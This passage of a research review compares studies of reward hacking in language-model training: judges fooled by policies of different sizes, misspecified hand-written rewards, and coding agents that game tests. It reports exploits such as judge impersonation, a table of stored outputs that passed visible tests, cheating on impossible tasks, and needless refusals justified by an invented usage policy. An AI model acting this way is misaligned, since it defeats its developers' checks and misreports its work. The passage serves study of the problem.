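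Accuracy fell substantially under the weaker judges. Under the weakest Qwen judge, the smaller policy lost 24 points and the larger one lost 18. Those losses were nearly three quarters of the smaller policy's starting accuracy and less than a third of the larger one's.

### Does the judge or the capability gap set the pace?

Wang looked beyond policy size and mainly asked whether exploitation depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy or only on how good the judge is. If it depends on the gap, a judge far ahead of the policy should take longer to exploit than one only slightly ahead.

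To distinguish between these accounts, Wang chose two pairs of runs in which the weaker judge had the larger capability gap over its policy. In the first pair, the smaller policy trained under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy trained under the 7-billion-parameter judge, with a gap of 1.49. The gap account predicts that the 3-billion-parameter judge would take at least as long to exploit. But its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner at the threshold of 0.5 and 2.6 times sooner at 0.3, and the plateau was twice as high.

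The second pair matched the smaller policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge (a gap of 1.76) and the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge (a gap of 0.99). The result was in the same direction. At 0.5, the smaller policy exploited its weaker judge 1.9 times sooner than the larger policy exploited its stronger one.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the capability gap between policy and judge alone determines how quickly the policy exploits the judge. But each pair changes both the policy and the judge, so they only show that a better judge can matter more than a smaller gap. With a policy much larger than 1.5 billion parameters, the gap might matter more.

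Wang compared how well the gap and the judge's AUC predicted the results across all 12 pairings. AUC measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Rank correlation with | Plateau | Log of onset (threshold 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) |
| Capability gap | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and only the one for the correlation between AUC and plateau excludes zero. Better judges were fooled less deeply, but Wang couldn't formally show that AUC predicts either depth or pace better than the gap does. The two measures are hard to separate because the gap is a transformed AUC minus a constant for each policy, and there are only two policies. The intervals are also too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

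Wang therefore concludes that the judge determines how far policies exploit it, and that the evidence on how quickly they do so weighs against the capability-gap explanation but is not conclusive.

#### What was fixed in advance

The study had seven stages, and Wang recorded a cryptographic hash of each stage's plan before starting its runs, so that any later change to the plan could be detected. The plan for the second stage fixed the two pairs and the threshold of 0.5, but called the pairs descriptive comparisons, not formal tests. Wang chose the plateau measure after seeing the Qwen results but before any Llama run. The comparisons of the pairs at 0.3, the AUC correlations and the formula for the capability gap all came later.

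Wang also tested whether a judge's weakness could be predicted before training. He screened eight candidate measures on the existing results, picked the best one, and tested it on three new judges without changing it. That measure ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ranked all three correctly. Three judges are too few for this to mean much, because a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of being perfect.

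#### Judge size and judge family

Within each judge family, policies fooled larger judges less deeply. The plateau fell by 0.16 from the 1.5- to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by 0.44 from the 3- to the 7-billion-parameter one. It fell by 0.16 between the two Llama judges and by 0.14 between the two OLMo-2 judges, though the OLMo-2 interval just touches zero. The judges within the Llama and OLMo-2 families come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

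The judge's model family mattered at least as much as its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau against the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The OLMo-2 judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers despite having 15 times as many parameters as the policy. A developer who only checks that the judge is larger than the policy could be badly misled.

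Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, and those two models solve problems about equally well. The smaller judge's AUC was slightly higher than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, and the policy fooled the two judges at nearly the same step (18 and 17, at a threshold of 0.3). Their plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse. Wang had first tried a judge from the policy's own family, but it was too inaccurate to qualify. The study therefore barely covers the case that developers worry about most, in which the judge is clearly less able than its policy.

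### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues did study that regime, with their Gemini policy that overtakes its judge early in training. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance, fell steadily during training. The reward from the judge kept rising, while the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. When the reward instead came from a program that checked the answers, accuracy peaked at 77%.

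Unlike Wang's policies, this one developed blatant tricks. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the same policy hacked it faster. Wang cites this result as agreeing with the finding that larger judges in a family are fooled less deeply. Wang also takes the gap account partly from this paper, which describes reward hacking as worsening "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". But weakening the judge makes it less accurate and also widens the policy's lead over it, so both accounts predict faster hacking. The experiment used only one policy, and separating the accounts would require a second policy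 of a different strength.

The experiment mainly tested debate, in which the policy also plays a critic that argues against its own solutions before the judge decides. Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about 2 points, which closed 45% of the gap to the level reached with the answer-checking program. The weakened judge needed an extra round in which the policy answered the critic. With that round, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic alone.

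Debate is relevant to policy size because a stronger policy also makes a stronger critic, so not all of its extra ability works against the judge. But the critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Under the weakened judge, it also invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing.

### Creative writing with policies of four sizes

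Raychev and colleagues varied both judge size and policy size over a wider range than Wang did, on a task where no program can check the answers. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as their gold judge, using 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to teach it to predict which story got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels on about 21,800 more pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

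Each judge had two forms. An answer-only judge immediately picks the better story and learns by imitating the gold labels. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning first and learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold label. The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair didn't count if the judge picked a different story each time.

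The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%.

#### Larger judges

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already much larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 versus 1,451).

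The thinking judges were more accurate on the test set, but the policy trained by the answer-only judge had the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference over all eight was 126 points. Ratings also fell further after the peak with thinking judges, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for answer-only judges.

Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. One thinking judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. A judge's accuracy on stories written by people evidently doesn't fully predict how accurately it will score the stories that a policy learns to write for it.

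#### Larger policies

The researchers then fixed the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the size of the policy. Under the answer-only judge, larger policies did better. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 1,736, compared with 1,488 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

Under the thinking judge, the largest policy again had the highest peak but reached it at about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy took until about step 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, around step 460. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that larger policies exploit a fixed judge sooner.

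The decline after the peak looks like overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the thinking judge's rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These ratings come from a different pool of comparisons, so they can't be compared with the other ratings. The 301-point fall means that stories from the end of training would win only about 15% of comparisons with stories from the peak if the gold judge decided.

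Whether a developer should make the policy or the judge larger also depends on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, averaged over the five best points of each run, while a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1,513. With thinking judges, the arrangement with the larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402 for the one with the larger policy.

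#### How far to trust the earlier peak

Raychev and colleagues say larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their results don't identify a mechanism or prove that extra capacity is harmful in itself. There are several reasons to agree with them.

Each setting had only one training run, and the ratings can change sharply within a few steps. The gold rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy under the thinking judge dropped from 577 to 502 in the last ten steps. The difference between a peak at step 130 and one at step 320 is large, but nobody knows how much it would vary across repeated runs.

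The larger policies peaked after fewer training steps, but we don't know whether they peaked at a lower KL divergence. They might also have changed more at each step, and so needed fewer steps to reach the KL at which the gold rating starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found the reverse in their own runs, where the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps, so we can't use steps as a substitute for KL when comparing policies of different sizes. Raychev and colleagues saved some KL values, but they can't fully reconstruct how their software processed them and advise against using them for precise comparisons.

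The gold judge may also favor policies trained against answer-only judges, because it is an answer-only judge from the same model family and may miss errors it shares with the smaller ones. When the researchers had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. The two best policies trained against answer-only judges also peaked at steps 430 and 450 of a run of about 460, so a longer run might have shown them declining too.

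Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking of the two kinds of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Policies readily hacked the judges that didn't reason, while policies trained by reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge. Their reasoning judges, unlike those of Raychev and colleagues, had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Some of the high scores were undeserved. One policy learned to refuse requests, claim that they violated an invented usage policy, and add a note praising the refusal. Given the conflicting rankings, it seems unlikely that reasoning itself makes a judge vulnerable to larger policies.

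### Smaller gains for larger policies

In an earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained far larger policies, with 9 to 200 billion parameters, against a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The researchers suggested that inaccurate reward models might be adding noise to training.

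The largest policy's true quality may have improved less because it had fewer mistakes left to correct, not because it exploited its reward model. Suppose training removes a tenth of each policy's mistakes. A policy that starts at 56% gains 4.4 points, and one that starts at 81% gains 1.9 points, even though the reward model worked equally well for both.

Having less room to improve probably explains only part of the largest policy's smaller gain. The 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of about 32% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its mistakes. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of its mistakes. A score of 71% would have been very high for a model on these benchmarks in 2024.

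The reward model could also have become less useful without being exploited. If it doesn't distinguish a strong policy's good answers from its bad ones, its scores are close to random, and training on them achieves little. To demonstrate exploitation, a study must measure the proxy reward and the true quality of each policy and show that they diverge more for the larger one. Hou and colleagues observed rewards that kept rising after benchmark scores leveled off, but they didn't report how this differed with policy size.

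They also found that the gains shrank with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model. That model was at least as large as every policy it scored, which is evidence against the capability gap as the main cause. Gao and colleagues likewise found a smaller gain for their larger policy, with no difference in the proxy–gold gap.

### Where the studies agree and why they differ

A better judge helped in all of these studies. Larger judges in the same family were harder to fool in Wang's experiments, and larger answer-only judges trained better creative-writing policies. Kenton and colleagues made hacking faster by weakening the judge. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, but only to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter one. There are exceptions, such as a test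 of general chat ability on which the smaller reward model did better.

In these studies, a larger policy was also usually the better one to use, even with a weak judge. Wang's larger policy was more accurate after 150 steps under every judge that scored both policies, and the largest creative-writing policy had the highest peak under both kinds of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on rubrics, and exploitation grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes.

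The studies disagree mainly about timing. Larger policies' gold ratings peaked much sooner under the creative-writing study's thinking judge, but Wang's larger policy usually took longer to fool its judge. The two studies measured different events. A gold rating peaks when the harm from exploitation starts to outweigh the benefits of training, while the onset of exploitation in Wang's study depends only on how often wrong answers pass. If larger policies learn everything faster, including how to write well, they could run out of real improvements to learn from the reward sooner without being better at finding the judge's errors.

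The tasks may also have affected how strongly training reinforced a successful exploit. Under GRPO, the credit for an accepted wrong answer depends on how many other answers in its group the judge accepts. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, an accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it is the only accepted answer, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the advantage of each is only about 0.5. In that study, which used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, exploitation took hold only on problems that the policy rarely solved.

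The same problems are easier for a larger policy, so the judge accepts more of its answers and each successful exploit gets less credit. This could explain why Wang's larger policy was often slower to fool the judge. It wouldn't apply to the creative-writing experiments, because online DPO makes one story the winner in every pair it uses, however good the policy already is. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to choose problems for each policy so that both have the same solve rate, and see whether the larger one still takes longer to fool the judge.

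The studies also differ in the range of policy sizes they tested. Both of Wang's policies may be too small to have abilities that would make exploitation much easier, and Wang acknowledges that testing two sizes can't rule out a sudden change at some larger scale. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with up to 32 billion parameters on an incomplete set of tests, and observed that the larger ones began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. A policy that can do this could deliberately look for a judge's errors, whereas Wang's policies seem to have made ordinary mistakes and kept the ones that the judge happened to accept.

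## Do more capable agents exploit hand-written rewards and tests more?

Developers sometimes write the reward by hand, as a formula or a set of tests, instead of training a reward model. People who claim that capability worsens exploitation usually cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). In its experiments with hand-written rewards, more capable agents often did worse by the measure the designer cared about. Later experiments with language models have had mixed results. Much seems to depend on whether a capable agent can earn the full reward by doing the task as intended.

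### Nine misspecified rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulations: highway traffic, an epidemic in a city modeled on Austin, Texas, the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Each agent trained on a proxy reward, and the researchers measured its performance with a separate gold reward.

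They varied the size of the networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Gold reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
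| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The gold reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of them.

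The clearest sudden drop came from the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed instead of short commute time. The agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

A made-up example shows why stopping gets a higher proxy reward. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 25 meters per second. If it stops, nine travel at 30 and one at 0, so the average speed, which is the proxy, rises to 27. But the stopped car never arrives, so the average commute becomes much longer. A better driver would have no reason to merge either, because the policy that maximizes this proxy leaves the car stopped on the ramp.

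#### When better play raised the gold reward

In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. One of the proxies rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the gold reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks earned more gold reward even though the proxy discouraged shooting, because they steered better, survived much longer, and got points for the checkpoints they passed.

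Some of the agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting. So the same proxy could lead to better play or to an exploit, depending on what the agent found during training.

#### How strong the evidence is

Two of the five declines look more like disagreements about goals than exploits. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. They scored worse because the gold reward was the cost of treatment, but a patient who cared only about health would have preferred them. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the gold reward also included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an emergency.

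Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, with less uniform results. In Riverraid, under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the gold reward, although larger networks had not. Finer control of the cars' acceleration also lowered the gold reward, and more frequent virus testing lowered it slightly. Both changes left the proxy reward about the same.

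Checking whether the proxy correlated with the gold reward would not have revealed most of these problems. Except for the average-speed proxy, the two were positively correlated in every case the researchers tested, including cases where the gold reward fell.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

Tests are the most common hand-written reward for language models that write software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

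More capable models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap reached zero. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

This trend is weaker evidence about exploitation than it seems. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden pass rate, and a smaller gap mostly means the model wrote a better program. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query and passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

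In one extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table because it had the higher visible score, so selection alone was enough to favor the exploit, as in best-of-n.

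More search can also make the problem worse for the same model. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, three frontier models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The proxy score improved on a larger share of tasks than real performance did, and the gap grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

A capable agent's work can also fail on cases that the tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a C compiler that passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed mainly by accepting invalid programs, and the large test suite its developers had relied on contained only valid ones.

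#### A training experiment with planted loopholes

Deliberate exploits became common when Beigi and colleagues trained coding models on tests with planted loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that tested as equal to any expected output. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set. A model with 14 billion parameters ended up hacking nearly 65% of the time. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49%, then fell to 12%.

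Two differences from SpecBench probably explain why exploits were so much more common here. Beigi and colleagues' model trained on the flawed reward, so an exploit that worked once became more likely the next time. Its exploits also took only a few lines of code, while the programming problems were hard enough that it never passed half of the complete tests, so a model able to find an exploit could still gain reward by using it.

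### Larger models under rewards for answering or refusing

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. They compared two hand-written rewards. The "outcome-only" reward checked whether the model had refused and whether it should have. The "answer-aware" reward also counted how many words the answer shared with a reference answer. A much larger model served as the gold judge and labeled a response as hacking if, for example, it refused unnecessarily or ignored the question.

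| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Hacking fell with size under both rewards. The formula for the outcome-only reward suggests a reason. For a dangerous request, the model gets +3 for refusing and −3 for answering. For a harmless one, it gets −1.5 for refusing and +1.5 for answering. If the model thinks a request is dangerous with probability p, refusing has the higher expected reward when

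3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/3. About 36% of the training requests were dangerous, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best by refusing everything. A larger model can presumably distinguish them more often, which gives it less reason to refuse harmless requests.

But better recognition doesn't fix the reward's other flaws. The formula gives the same +1.5 for any answer to a harmless request, however wrong it is, and subtracts 0.01 for every word. A model that recognized every request correctly would still get no extra reward for a useful answer. This may be why the gold judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses below those of the same model before reinforcement learning, even though the judge labeled only 18.3% as hacking.

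The answer-aware reward improved average quality at all four sizes, but at 32 billion parameters 26.4% of responses still got worse. Yao and colleagues then added points for words that matched a list of objects in the image. Hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every size, because a model could mention an object without using it to answer the question.

The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a large reward for one exact refusal sentence. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

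### Harder tasks make loopholes more useful

Testing the same model on easy and hard tasks varies how much it needs a loophole while keeping its training fixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text-based games. It gave five models access to files that contained each game's solution and source code with a bug they could exploit. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for instance, if a model's guess was too short, the program filled in the missing letters from the secret word.

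The researchers made three games harder by allowing two guesses instead of six in Wordle, adding disks in a second game, and shuffling more tiles in a third. Most models hacked more often as the games became harder, though each result comes from only ten games. A model may open a solution file out of curiosity, but repeated exploits and the models' written reasoning suggest that many hacks were deliberate. In a separate test, models hacked less when the researchers hid the solution deeper in the files or encrypted it.

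*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a similar pattern during training, in which models solved problems honestly for a while and then often returned to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

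A simple model combines these effects. Suppose an agent first tries to solve a problem honestly and looks for a loophole only if it fails. The share of problems it exploits is then

(1 − s) · f · u,

where s is the chance that it solves the problem honestly, f is the chance that it finds a loophole after failing, and u is the chance that it uses a loophole it has found. Greater ability raises both s and f, which push in opposite directions.

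For example, suppose u is 1. A weak agent that solves 20% of problems and finds half the loopholes exploits 40% of problems. A strong agent that solves 80% and finds every loophole exploits only 20%. On harder problems, where the weak agent solves 5% and the strong one solves 10%, they exploit 47.5% and 90%. The same increase in ability can therefore reduce exploitation on easy tasks and increase it on hard ones.

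This reasoning applies only if an honest solution can earn as much reward as an exploit. A correct program passes every test, so a good programmer doesn't need to cheat. In the highway simulation, however, merging earns less reward than stopping, so an agent that can merge will still stop.

### Why comparing released models doesn't isolate capability

Many studies compare existing models from different companies. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and declined to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons. The models differ in training, architecture and prompting as well as size, and studies often give them different tasks. In the simple model above, a difference in hacking rates could come from s, f or u, but only s and f are forms of ability.

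*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two models that probably differ most in u. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Parameter count can't explain this difference, because both models have 671 billion parameters. Other parts of the later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

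*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. This fits the simple model, because nobody can solve an impossible task honestly and greater ability can only help in finding the exploit. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older, less capable one, and prompts can matter even more than capability.

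On another set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loosely worded instructions. Under stricter instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. How similar the two models appear therefore depends on which instructions the evaluator uses.

The opportunity to exploit tests also varies. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, reports far more hacking when a problem's instructions are ambiguous than when they are clear. Thaman found that tightening the test environment cut exploit rates by a relative 88% without reducing task success.

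Roth and colleagues' results for 12 released models show that a model's ability ranking may be a poor guide to how often it hacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of games without hacking (58.3%) and hacked in 9.5% of runs. GLM-5.1 won almost as many without hacking (56.9%) but hacked in 25.9% of runs. Gemma 4 won the fewest without hacking, and its hacking rate was about the same as Claude's.

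Pan's and Yao's teams each avoid most of these problems by training networks or models of different sizes on the same reward. Their results still disagree, so differences in training and prompts can't be the whole explanation.

### What carries over to learned reward models

Honest success probably plays the same role with learned reward models. If a learned judge only labels answers correct or incorrect, a policy that answers correctly can already earn close to the full reward, much as a correct program passes its tests. This may be one reason Wang's larger policy was usually slower to fool its judges. A reward model trained on comparisons has no maximum score. However good an honest answer is, a longer or more flattering one may score higher, so the policy's situation can be closer to the car's on the ramp.

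Findings about where hand-written rewards fail are harder to apply to learned reward models. A hand-written rule has the same loophole for every agent, and a stronger agent may find it or no longer need it. A learned reward model also stays the same unless someone retrains it, but a stronger policy may write different kinds of answers, and so encounter different errors and avoid those that affect only clumsy answers.

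Developers can also read a hand-written rule and close the loopholes they find, which they can't do directly with a learned reward model's weights. But the policy may adapt. Beigi and colleagues took a model that had already learned to hack and closed two of its three loopholes. After 60 more training steps, it was exploiting the remaining one in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which loophole they had left open. In another run, they switched to the complete tests, and hacking fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought the flawed tests back, the model reached a 25% hacking rate in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

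## Which reward model errors can a stronger policy exploit, and why?

A policy can exploit an error in its reward model only if the policy sometimes writes answers that the reward model overrates. Training then makes those answers more common. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer for the reward model to overrate, but a larger share of them may be convincing enough to score well.

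### Reweighting the reference policy

The ideal result of training with a KL penalty shows how these two effects combine. For a single prompt, training chooses the probability π(y) of each answer to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

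r(y) − λ( log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + μ = 0,

where μ is a constant that keeps the total at 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ),

which is the formula from Korbak and colleagues. The reward model sets the factors exp( r(y)/λ ), and the reference policy sets the probabilities that they multiply.

In an invented example, every answer is correct, plainly wrong or persuasively wrong, and the reward model scores these 1, 0 and 2 respectively. With λ = 1/3, the factor is exp(3r), which is about 20 for correct answers, 1 for plainly wrong ones and 403 for persuasively wrong ones. A weak policy starts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. Multiplying these by the factors gives 6.03, 0.69 and 4.03, for a total of 10.75, so the trained policy is correct 6.03/10.75 = 56% of the time.

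| Policy | Correct, before → after | Plainly wrong, before → after | Persuasively wrong, before → after | Average proxy reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% → 56% | 69% → 6% | 1% → 38% | 0.32 → 1.31 |
| Strong, many persuasive errors | 60% → 23% | 30% → 1% | 10% → 77% | 0.80 → 1.76 |
| Strong, few persuasive errors | 85% → 97% | 14.9% → 1% | 0.1% → 2% | 0.85 → 1.01 |

The reward model and the penalty are the same in all three rows. Training nearly doubles the weak policy's accuracy, ruins one strong policy and improves the other. The ruined policy ends with the highest proxy reward, so a developer who compared only proxy rewards would choose it.

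Training raises accuracy in this example if persuasive errors make up less than 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)), or 4.7%, of the policy's mistakes. They make up 1.4% of the weak policy's mistakes, 25% of the first strong policy's and 0.7% of the second strong policy's. Training can therefore lower a policy's accuracy even if it starts with fewer mistakes than a policy that training improves.

The first strong policy's accuracy also starts to decline sooner. As we gradually weaken the penalty, it peaks at 63% at 0.06 nats of KL, while the weak policy's accuracy peaks at 64% at 0.76 nats. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL. That would be consistent with this explanation if the two policies, which had imitated the same human answers, made persuasive errors at similar rates.

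Some evidence suggests that stronger models make more convincing mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier whose rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. It also describes an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained a planted trigger. The loss of accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's reward advantage and how often the policy used it before training. One trigger, the word "python", left the policy with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a loss, because its reward advantage was too small.

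However, the starting frequency doesn't determine when exploitation begins. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same initial policy can begin hacking at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the training problems or the number of answers sampled.

### When accepted mistakes and correct answers earn the same reward

The invented reward model scores persuasive errors higher than correct answers. But many judges only accept or reject, so a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. The formula then multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes ideal training under such a judge as a filter that removes rejected answers without changing the mix of accepted ones.

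If a judge accepts every correct answer, keeping only the answers it accepts can't lower accuracy, but it may help a strong policy very little. Suppose a weak policy is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 32% of its mistakes, while a strong policy is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its mistakes. (The accuracies are invented, and the acceptance rates match the verifier that caught 68% and 17% of wrong answers.) Filtering then raises the weak policy's accuracy by 27 points, to 57%, but the strong policy's by only 4 points, to 64%. This happens even though neither policy has learned to make more convincing mistakes.

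Real training differs from the filter because it changes the policy in small steps. Even if each prompt had its own parameters, the more probable of two equally rewarded answers would become even more likely relative to the other. This helps a policy that already gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Language models also use the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt changes the answers to others.

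Li and colleagues measured this second effect in a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same designated wrong answer. Before training, the designated wrong answer made up 12.8% of what the checker accepted, averaged over problems. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but rose to an average of 16.0% when all 64 problems had the same one. True accuracy was 97% with different wrong answers and 84% with a shared one.

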